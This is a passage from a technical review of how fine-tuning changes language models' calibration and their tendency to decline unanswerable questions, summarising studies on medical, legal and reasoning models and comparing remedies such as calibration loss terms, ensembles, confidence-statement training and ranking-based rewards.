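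With two options, the general model's typical margin of 1.64 on jargon errors corresponds to a confidence of 0.84, and the medical model's margin of 3.04 corresponds to 0.95. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore withhold a typical jargon error from the general model but let through one from the medical model.

Nearly all the errors that only the medical model made were non-jargon words classed as jargon, such as "tablet" in a medication order. Temperature scaling would make these answers less confident without correcting any of them. Subtracting a constant from the "jargon" logit could correct some, but the model would then miss some real jargon.

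Keng and Sun also looked inside the models for the source of the tilt. They split each model's logits into the direct contributions of its parts and used labelled examples to learn a new weight for each part. In the medical model, the new weights almost eliminated the contributions of two parts that pushed it strongly towards answering "jargon", and accuracy on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by one percentage point. Mostly the same parts carried information about jargon in both models, which suggests that fine-tuning changed those parts' influence more than it moved the information to other parts. The method measures only direct contributions, so it could miss changes that act through later layers.

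The study can't establish that medical fine-tuning caused the overconfidence, because Keng and Sun compare a single pair of models that differ in both training data and training procedure. They tried to train a controlled version but did not get a reliable model. The jargon labels are also imperfect, because they picked the ordinary terms with an automatic filter that compares medical definitions with everyday ones. Both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and some of their errors may be faults in the labels.

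## Whether specialised models still decline questions they cannot answer

Fine-tuning can also change whether a model declines to answer. A model that used to reply "I don't know" when asked about an obscure person may invent a biography after fine-tuning. This change appears in the model's answers, unlike the medical Llama's overconfidence, which appeared in its probabilities.

### How the tests work

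Researchers write or alter questions so that no definite answer is right, then mix them with ordinary questions.

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Delete the quantities from a maths problem and keep its last sentence | Ask for the quantities or point out that they are missing |
| Removed option | Replace the correct option with another wrong one | Choose "none of these" |
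| False premise | Ask in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize | Correct the premise |
| Invented concept | Ask how to treat a disease that doesn't exist | Say that the disease is unknown |

*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

These tests need to measure both how often the model declines unanswerable questions, called abstention recall, and how often it declines answerable ones, because a model that declines everything has perfect recall but is useless. Training a model to abstain can make it decline too many answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found this with two models that attempted fewer than 45% of the answerable questions.

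Selective risk also counts wrong answers to questions that have a right one, so neither rate measures it. On expert-level exam questions, 79% of the unanimous answers from Wang and colleagues' medical system were wrong although a correct option was available, so a test of missing answers would not count these errors.

Selective risk also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. In the earlier mixture formula, they count as a foreign source with a risk of 100%, because every answer to them is wrong. Suppose a model answers 40% of the unanswerable questions and 90% of the answerable ones, and 10% of its answers to the answerable ones are wrong. Its selective risk is 12% if 5% of all questions are unanswerable and 24% if 30% are.

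### Training for reasoning

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They cover false premises, outdated facts, medical cases with missing details and questions nobody can answer, among others. For maths and science, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all of which are now old. A small Llama model classified whether each reply declined to answer, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time.

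Abstention recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on the medical cases. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the general models they were fine-tuned from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in maths and science, the fields the training was meant to improve. In those fields, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable problems but often invented the missing quantities in unanswerable ones. Letting it reason for longer raised accuracy further, while abstention stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another.

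Two pairs of models are a small sample, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Tülu 3, an open family of language models, has a public copy of the model from each stage of training. The first two stages, which used example replies and then pairs of replies with the better one marked, made the model decline most kinds of unanswerable question more often. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it decline less often. Questions with missing context were an exception, because the model already declined them much less often after the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

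*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they tended to abstain less reliably than versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

### Legal citations with the correct holding removed

Lawyers need models that decline questions they cannot answer, because courts have sanctioned people for citing cases that don't support their argument. Demir (2026) studied this in *Commit or Abstain?* using CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset built from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose that case's holding (what the court decided) from five options.

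Demir added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings". In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. He tested six language models and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
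|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | language | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | language | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev has the fewest wrong picks, but mostly because it chooses "none" so readily. The probability that pplx-decider gives to "none" better separates answerable questions from those with a missing holding, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.78 for Jev. If a user lowered the probability at which pplx-decider declines until it wrongly declined 4.2% of the answerable questions, as Gemini does, it would recognise 57.7% of the missing holdings instead of 43.5%. Gemini recognised 62.2%.

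The language models in the main study did not report their confidence. In a pilot on 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. On questions with no correct holding, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

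Withholding answers when the model's stated confidence was below 0.90 considerably reduced the number of wrong picks. But someone who trusted the model's percentages would have had little reason to set the threshold that high. Finding it required labelled questions, including some with the correct holding removed.

#### The fine-tuned legal models

Demir also fine-tuned two models on CaseHOLD. The first was a small legal version of BERT, trained on all 42,509 training questions. It was right on 75.7% of the original questions and 61.3% of the questions in the test that removed some correct holdings. He doesn't report how often it picked a holding when none was correct, but the accuracies give a rough limit. If it was right on at most 75.7% of the questions that kept their correct holding, it must have chosen "none" on at least 30% of the questions that lost it. Adding Jev's probabilities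 to the training made it choose "none" more often without making it more accurate.

The second was Qwen3-8B, a general language model, which he fine-tuned with LoRA on 10,000 questions. He trained one copy on the correct answers and another on Jev's probabilities. The last two columns of the next table treat "none" as an abstention and are derived from Demir's published rates.

| Qwen3-8B | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct | AUROC of "none" | Coverage | Selective risk |
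|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.66 | 36% | 47% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.78 | 62% | 31% |
| Trained on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.89 | 76% | 27% |

After fine-tuning on correct answers, the model more often picked a holding when none was correct. But the original model had chosen "none" for most questions, whether or not they had a correct holding. The fine-tuned model answered twice as many questions with a much lower selective risk, and it was far better at distinguishing questions that had a correct holding from those that did not. ECE also fell from 0.50 to 0.02.

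Some training questions had the correct holding removed, so the model saw examples where "none" was the right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely include such examples. A copy trained only on questions with a correct holding would probably choose "none" much less often, but Demir did not test one. He also trained each copy only once.

### Medical questions with missing information

The medical tests of 2026 mostly use general models, so they are better evidence about medical questions than about medical fine-tuning. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) provide one useful exception in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They took questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. They used a language model to find the fact each question depended on most and rewrite the question without it, then added an option to abstain.

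The models tested included Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B, Google's medical version of it. On 700 AMBOSS questions with a fact removed, Gemma abstained ten times and MedGemma three times. When the prompt included worked examples, the counts rose to 31 and 10. MedGemma was more accurate on the complete questions (43% against 33%), so it had gained knowledge but abstained less often. Both models abstained so rarely that the difference hardly matters in practice, and one pair of models can't show that medical training caused it.

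These low rates may be partly due to the prompt, in which the models were told that one option was correct and asked to make their best effort to choose it. Some of the altered questions were also still answerable. Human annotators checked 49 and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38. Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. After the change, GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer to 60% of the AMBOSS questions, down from 76%.

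A high abstention rate can be misleading too. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 45% of the questions with a fact removed, but also on 37% of the complete ones. This fits with *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), which argues that just adding an "Unknown" option can make a model decline problems it can solve.

Machcha and colleagues also report that Qwen models abstain less in "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering. Their AMBOSS figures don't support this, because the thinking-mode results seem to come from a processing error. For every Qwen model, the published thinking-mode accuracy on complete questions matches the average of two results without thinking, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without. The table also gives thinking-mode results for Qwen2.5 models, which have no such mode.

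#### Removing the correct option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and left the clinical facts unchanged. They then asked five general models to answer each question and state their confidence.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Wrong with a confidence of about 0.8 or more |
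|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |

GPT-5 declined about half as often as GPT-4o, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have let through fewer than half as many wrong answers from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. When the correct option was removed, GPT-5's mean confidence fell 12 points from 0.81, while GPT-4o's fell only five. A builder might therefore prefer GPT-5 if they can use a threshold, and GPT-4o if they rely on the model to decline by itself.

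The low abstention rates partly reflect the wording of the answer options. The questions still contained all their clinical facts, so a model that worked out the right diagnosis and didn't see it listed had no accurate option to choose. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids this problem by offering "None of the other answers is correct" when the correct answer has been removed and "There is not enough information" when the context has been removed.

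In another condition, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact but added warnings that some details might be missing. The models' accuracy and confidence barely changed, which the researchers count as a failure to recognise uncertainty. That criticism seems unfair, because no details were missing and the models were right about as often as before, so there was no good reason for their confidence to fall.

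### Two explanations for lost abstention

Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining may teach it to guess. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, once they have learned them, make more mistakes about facts they had learned before. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model answers unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to answer unfamiliar examples. If the target reply for those examples is "I don't know", the model learns to give that reply instead of guessing.

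The fine-tuning loss suggests how this could happen. As the previous section explained, cross-entropy pushes down each wrong answer in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.8 on unfamiliar questions and 0.01 on familiar ones, and the training data always supply a definite answer. Each unfamiliar example then pushes "I don't know" down 80 times as hard as a familiar one. (This treats a whole reply as a single class, which is a simplification.)

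This finding can hold even though, in the earlier tests, Llama3-8B had a lower ECE after fine-tuning on unknown questions than on known ones. Every question in those tests had a correct option, and a model can become less confident in each option without ever declining to answer.

The rival explanation is that a fine-tuned model still distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but no longer declines the unanswerable ones. The two explanations overlap, since training on unknown answers might suppress only the words "I don't know", but they differ on whether the model has lost the distinction. One test is whether any signal from the model, such as the probability of "none" or its written reasoning, still separates the two kinds of question as well as it did before fine-tuning.

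Several results suggest that specialised models can still tell, at least to some extent, which questions they cannot answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* reports that reasoning models identify missing information early. However, when the judge in AbstentionBench read the reasoning as well as the answer, it also counted more answerable questions as declined. This was clearest for the s1.1 model, because its training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself. Some of the doubt is therefore a stylistic habit that appears on any question.

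A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Models that couldn't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones would have declined more of both, so the result suggests that the tested models had some ability to distinguish them that they weren't using. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

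*SEAT* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance about unfamiliar subjects before they were fine-tuned on a separate set of new facts, but gave confident, invented answers afterwards. Its analysis suggests that fine-tuning had displaced the internal representations linked to abstention. This would explain the lost behaviour, though the displaced representations might still encode the difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects in another form.

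Unknown facts can't be the whole cause, because the last stage of Tülu 3's training used maths problems and instructions with checkable answers, and it still reduced abstention. A simpler explanation is that the training rewarded definite answers and contained few questions for which declining was right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that researchers have barely studied how individual fine-tuning examples change abstention.

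The cleanest experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on facts it can already recall, a second on facts it cannot, and a third on the same facts as the second but with "I don't know" as the answer. It would then test each copy in an unrelated field, measuring how often it declines and how well its probability of declining separates questions it can answer from those it cannot.

A builder can run the second measurement on a single model, before and after fine-tuning, with a few hundred altered questions. If the model declines less often but its probability of declining still separates answerable from unanswerable questions well, a new threshold on that probability can restore much of the lost caution. If the separation has worsened, no threshold can restore it, and the builder needs another score or different training.

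## Fine-tuning methods that keep confidence reliable outside the domain

Fine-tuning methods can change the loss, the weights, the model's stated confidence or the reward. Researchers have tested all four approaches on questions from outside the training data, but some tests use a distant subject or task while others use questions much like the training set. Some studies also omit the model before fine-tuning from the comparison, so a method that only undoes part of the harm from fine-tuning looks like an improvement on the original model.

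### A loss that treats known facts differently

Wang and colleagues, who found that training on known facts makes a model overconfident, built a remedy on that finding. They add a calibration term to the loss, but only for training examples that the model already knows:

- known examples: cross-entropy + α × calibration term
- unknown examples: cross-entropy alone

Wang and colleagues count an example as known if its cross-entropy is below a cut-off, because repeatedly sampling the model's answers to find out what it knows would be too slow during training. They refit the cut-off as training goes on, using a separate set of labelled examples. This sorting was about 99% accurate on multiple-choice data and 84% on two sets with written answers.

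Researchers have tried adding three calibration terms to the fine-tuning loss. Label smoothing takes a small part of the right answer's target probability and spreads it evenly over all the answers, including the right one. With two classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the right answer's target is 0.95, so the loss is lowest when its logit is 2.9 above the other and rises again beyond that margin. A margin penalty applies only to logits that are more than a set distance below the top one. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability across answers. With each term, widening the margin on a right answer eventually stops lowering the loss.

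The table gives ECE in per cent for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 18.0 | 23.4 |
| Average of 4 dropout runs | 9.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Ensemble of 3 models | 6.0 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| Label smoothing on known facts | 2.5 | 7.5 | 14.8 |
| Margin penalty on known facts | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
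| Entropy bonus on known facts | 7.3 | 2.8 | 9.5 |

The calibration terms barely reduce accuracy here and add no computation at inference. When Wang and colleagues applied them to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, accuracy fell, because the model needs the full cross-entropy signal to learn new facts.

The 9.5% in psychology is optimistic, though, because a developer who chose the variant with the lowest in-domain ECE would pick label smoothing and get 14.8%. By the previous estimate, the ordinary model with a well-fitted temperature would still be overconfident by about 12 points in psychology, so two of the three variants may do no better.

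The entropy bonus also seems to work partly by lowering confidence everywhere. Its ECE is higher on OpenBookQA, where the model is right 86% of the time, than on ARC-Challenge, where it is right 79% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the model's mean confidence is around 80% on both, which is too low for OpenBookQA and about right for ARC-Challenge. Lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration when the new domain is harder than the training domain, but worsens it when the new domain is easier. ECE doesn't measure whether the model has become better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct.

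Psychology is a new subject for a model trained on elementary science, but both tests are multiple-choice. The gains were similar when the format changed too. Ordinary fine-tuning on written answers to HotpotQA questions gave an ECE of 28.8% on MMLU law, compared with 14.9% when the entropy bonus was added. On ARC-Challenge, the entropy bonus lowered ECE only from 15.9% to 13.5%, while the margin penalty lowered it to 3.0%. None of these comparisons includes the model before fine-tuning.

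### Penalties that tie the model to its original

Another kind of penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. It adds β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model's output and the new one's. For a two-class example that the original model answers correctly with probability p₀, the combined loss is lowest when the new model's probability is

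(1 + βp₀) / (1 + β)

With β = 1 and p₀ = 0.73, the target probability is 0.865. The penalty therefore acts like label smoothing with a different target for each question, so the model can stay less confident on questions that were hard for the original model. A developer can also apply the penalty to unlabelled questions from other domains, using the original model's probabilities as the targets.

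The penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes. If p₀ is 0.99 for answers that are right only 70% of the time, the penalty keeps the new model overconfident. It makes most sense when the original is well calibrated outside the domain, which the Qwen3 models measured earlier were not.

There is little direct evidence on whether limiting changes in how a model divides probability among the answer options keeps its confidence reliable outside the fine-tuning domain. The drift penalty that Saeed and colleagues used is not a proper test, because it did not limit those changes directly.

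### Averaging over several sets of weights

Fine-tuning data only partly determine a model's behaviour. Several copies trained from different random initializations should agree on questions similar to the training data and disagree on others, so averaging their predictions should lower confidence outside the domain.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their ensemble of three cut ECE by 46% in-domain but by only 20% in psychology. The reductions were 52% and 15% for Llama2-13B, and 40% and 13% for Qwen2.5-7B. All the copies start from the same pretrained weights and are trained on the same data, so they probably share many of their out-of-domain mistakes. Ensembles raised accuracy in most tests, and for Llama3-8B the gain was 3.2 points on OpenBookQA and 1.6 in psychology. An ensemble of three requires training three models and running all three on every question.

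Bayesian forms of LoRA are designed to get this effect from a single training run. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tune as usual and then estimate how far the LoRA weights could move without greatly raising the training loss. They treat the weights as uncertain by that amount and average the model's predictions over that uncertainty.

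Suppose two questions both have a margin of 4, so the model gives both answers a confidence of 0.98. If the margin has a standard deviation of 1 on the first question and 4 on the second, the average confidence is 0.97 on the first and about 0.82 on the second. A single temperature would give both answers the same confidence, because their margins are equal. Whether real out-of-domain questions get the larger spread has to be tested, and Wang and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

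Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones takes less compute, since it needs no retraining and only one run per question. With LoRA, this means using W + λBA with λ between 0 and 1. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, found that such averages made image classifiers more accurate under distribution shift. That result is about accuracy, and halving the weight change doesn't necessarily halve the change in confidence. A developer would have to measure both accuracy and confidence for a few values of λ.

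### Training a model to state its confidence

Users who see only text can't read a model's probabilities. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, therefore trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state better confidence scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question and find the commonest.
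2. Count how many of the ten match it.
3. Look up how often the commonest answer is right at that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with mostly ten options per question, eight matches out of ten might go with an accuracy of only 35%.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the commonest answer with that accuracy as its confidence, plus or minus a little random noise.

The model learns to state, from a single answer, a confidence estimate that would otherwise require sampling ten answers. On the three training domains, this stated confidence predicted errors about as well as agreement among ten samples did, with an error AUROC of 0.67 to 0.86 compared with 0.71 to 0.80.

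The training data combined MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA. The test sets were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal reasoning tasks). The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini. The "joint" columns are for a model that also learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

| Test set | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC joint | ECE before | ECE after | ECE joint |
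|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 10% | 18% | 13% |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 33% | 20% | 15% |

These figures include the model before fine-tuning. The ranking, which a new threshold can't repair, improved on all three test sets, but an AUROC of 0.66 on LegalBench is still poor. Llama-3.1-70B improved more with joint training, reaching an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 5% on MetaMedQA, and an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 3% on LegalBench. But its AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

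The new domains are less distant than they sound, because MMLU-Pro already contains questions on health and law, but MetaMedQA adds invented conditions and the options "none of the above" and "I don't know". LegalBench is probably the most demanding of the three because it consists of legal tasks rather than exam questions.

#### Where transfer failed

Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA for both models. GPT-4.1-mini answered about 80% of those questions correctly, compared with 20–50% of the training-domain test questions, and each TruthfulQA question has only two options. The model probably became too cautious. Agreement in eight samples out of ten is a much better sign that an answer is right when there are two options than when there are ten.

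Training on one domain transferred unevenly to others. A model trained only on GSM8K got better at ranking its answers on MMLU-Pro, where AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.62, but worse on TriviaQA, where it fell from 0.75 to 0.71. Training only on TriviaQA cut accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%. ECE improved from 75% to 38%, so a builder who checked only calibration would have missed the drop in accuracy.

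Training models to express confidence by comparing two questions did not improve their numerical confidence, and training them on numerical confidence did not improve their comparisons. Training on both tasks improved numerical confidence in both models, but it left Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

The very large in-domain gains should be read with caution. ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 61% to 5% or less, but Steyvers and colleagues had removed many questions on which all ten sampled answers matched. Removing them lowered the accuracy of the most common answers from 54% to 31% and made the original model look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions.

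Leaving out step 3 and training on raw agreement raised ECE on MMLU-Pro to 31% but hardly changed the ranking. Someone without labelled training data could still train a useful score this way, then set its threshold on a smaller labelled set. Removing the noise from step 4 didn't affect the ranking either, but the model then used only 12 different confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 81, which limits the choice of threshold.

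### Rewarding a good ranking

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target answer. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces several answers to each question, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

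An earlier method, RLCR, subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome from the reward. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is smallest when the model states p, so this reward encourages calibration. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* proposes RLSR, which directly rewards how well confidence ranks the answers. It pools the answers to many questions, sorts them by stated confidence and gives each the weight it has in AURC. This weight is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong.

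In a pool of four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so an error in the most confident answer counts about eight times as much as one in the least confident. AURC alone would give every right answer zero, however confident, while the signed version also encourages a gap between right and wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which had supporting paragraphs removed. The out-of-domain columns show averages over six datasets, including ones on trivia, common sense, graduate-level science and maths.

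| Training | AURC, HotpotQA | AURC, other domains | Accuracy at 10% coverage, other domains | Accuracy at 50% coverage, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.44 | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| Reward for right answers | 0.56 | 0.47 | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.46 | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 62.0% | 59.5% |

These domains are distant enough from the training data to be a real test. Outside the training domain, both older rewards made selective prediction worse than the original model's, while RLSR improved it. The results were similar when the training data were maths problems, except that RLCR then also beat the original model. RLSR also had the best AURC on a set of programming problems, which neither training set included.

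The improvement may come as much from higher accuracy as from better ranking of answers by confidence. Reducing coverage from 50% to 10% raises accuracy outside the domain by only 2.5 points with RLSR, compared with 4.2 points for the original model.

RLSR's reward can favor high confidence even when an answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is (2p − 1) times its weight. This expected reward grows with confidence whenever p is above 0.5, so it is highest at the highest confidence for an answer with a 60% chance of being right as well as for one with a 95% chance. The pool's total reward is highest when answers are ranked by their chance of being right, but training credits each answer only with its own reward. Taken to the limit, this would leave only two levels of confidence, the highest and the lowest.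 The results suggest that training stops well before that point, but this weakness may be one reason why RLCR had the lower in-domain ECE (5%, against 24% for RLSR).

#### The medical test

The HotpotQA-trained models were also tested on MedQA, with a confidence threshold chosen on 1,272 validation questions to target 75% accuracy. On the test questions, RLSR reached 78.9% accuracy and RLCR 72.2%, but at coverages of only 3.0% and 1.4%. RLSR got 30 of 38 answers right, and RLCR got 13 of 18.

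Those numbers are too small to tell the methods apart. A system with a true error rate of 25% would make 8 or fewer errors in 38 answers about 36% of the time, so this result would not certify the target either. RLSR's threshold was already a stated confidence of 1.0, so a builder who needed more accuracy could not raise it.

The method also depends on a large pool. With 48 questions and 32 answers to each, AURC outside the domain was 0.41. It rose to 0.47 with 32 questions and 0.48 with 16, both worse than the original model's 0.44. In-domain AURC rose only from 0.44 to 0.45, so a developer who used fewer questions to save compute would not notice the problem from in-domain results. Halving the number of answers per question raised AURC outside the domain only to 0.42. RLSR also requires questions whose answers a program or another model can check.

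### Learned abstention policies

A developer can make abstention one of the model's possible outputs instead of applying a threshold afterwards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the best policy is then to answer when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should answer when its chance of being right is above 75% if λ = 3, or above 90% if λ = 9. If λ = 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining, which fits the loss of abstention in the last stage of Tülu 3's training.

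The penalty fixes the trade-off before deployment. A hospital that later wants a 95% cut-off would have to retrain the model. With a confidence score, it could raise the threshold instead. The policy can also fail out-of-domain, as a threshold does, because the model must still estimate p on unfamiliar questions.

Supervised training can also teach abstention, by pairing questions that the model gets wrong with the reply "I don't know". Kang and colleagues found that models treat unfamiliar questions as they learned to treat unfamiliar examples in training, which suggests that abstention should carry over to new domains. The main danger is excessive abstention, as *DeclineCraft* found. Demir's fine-tuned Qwen3-8B avoided this and became much better at recognising questions with no correct option. However, it was trained and tested on the same legal dataset, so it may have learned to recognise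 when a holding is missing rather than to be cautious in general.

To keep the trade-off adjustable, a developer can train the abstention reply and then use its probability as a confidence score.

### Bilevel calibration of aligned models

Some builders start from a general assistant that is already overconfident and have no labelled questions from the domain where they will use it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, propose further training for this case. They extend temperature scaling by giving each token its own scale and its own added constant, then solve two linked problems:

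- The lower problem finds weights that predict the training answers well under the current scales and constants.
- The upper problem chooses scales and constants that spread out the model's probabilities on held-out inputs, which need no labels.

Solving both exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, which are impractical to compute for a large model. Instead, the method takes a few trial training steps to estimate how low the training loss could go. It then updates all the parameters to spread out the probabilities while keeping the loss near that estimate.

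Jin and colleagues argue that an overconfident model moving towards complete uncertainty may pass through a point where its confidence is about right. The spreading objective doesn't indicate where that point is. The training loss limits how far the model moves, and the researchers chose the remaining settings that gave the lowest ECE, which requires labels to compute.

In the first test, they trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other fields.

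| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, bilevel | Accuracy before | Accuracy, bilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (Tülu) | 17.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

The bilevel method lowered ECE on every model, while a temperature fitted on other data raised it on two of them. Mistral's ECE improved the most, but its accuracy fell by eight points. Results for Mistral and Llama varied considerably between training runs. Llama's average accuracy on five standard language benchmarks fell by 5.8 points.

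The comparison includes the original models, and free-form instructions differ substantially from exam questions. But Alpaca is a broad dataset, so the test is better evidence about how to repair a general assistant than about how to repair a model trained on a single field.

The second test used free-form answers, with training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA. Both are sets of trivia questions, so the shift is small. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used each group's share of the samples as its confidence. Mean calibration error fell from 8.5% to 6.7%, but the error hardly changed for two of the four models.

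Ordinary label smoothing produced a calibration error of 100% on Vicuna in this test. An error that large is possible only if the model gives the same answer in every sample and is always wrong, so training had broken the model. Applying label smoothing to every example may therefore be much riskier than applying it selectively, as Wang and colleagues did, although the two studies also differ in models and data.

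When Jin and colleagues had labelled data from the test domain, temperature scaling was usually better. It reached an ECE of 2.2% on Llama and 5.6% on Mistral, compared with 17.5% and 25.3% for the bilevel method. (The bilevel model had even trained on questions from that domain.)

### Choosing a method

Labelled questions from the new domain are more useful than any of these training methods. A builder can use them to fit a temperature, extend the fine-tuning data or train an error predictor, and to check whether the chosen method worked. Without them, the choice of method depends mostly on access and budget.

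| What the builder has | What to try first | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled questions from the new domain | A temperature fitted on them; an error predictor if the ranking is poor | Results on questions kept out of the fitting |
| A fine-tuning service but no access to weights | Stated confidence, trained on several domains and on comparisons | Underconfidence on easy questions; lost accuracy |
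| Weights and a small budget | A calibration term on known examples | AURC as well as ECE |
| Weights and enough compute for several runs per question | An ensemble of LoRA copies | Whether the copies disagree outside the domain |
| An overconfident general assistant and unlabelled inputs | Bilevel calibration | Accuracy, over more than one training run |
| Automatically checkable questions and a large training budget | RLSR with a large pool of answers | Coverage at the target risk |

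Even a small labelled test set from outside the domain is useful. With 200 questions and 75% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is about three points. That is small enough to detect overconfidence of 20 points, but too large to choose between label smoothing and the margin penalty, whose ECEs in psychology were 14.8% and 14.4%.

The builder should run the same test on the original model. With LoRA this takes little work, because removing the added matrices restores that model. If, outside the domain, the original model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than the fine-tuned model's do, and it is about as accurate, the builder can keep both models and send only in-domain questions to the fine-tuned one. This requires a way to identify in-domain questions.

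## Refitting thresholds after fine-tuning and monitoring them in use

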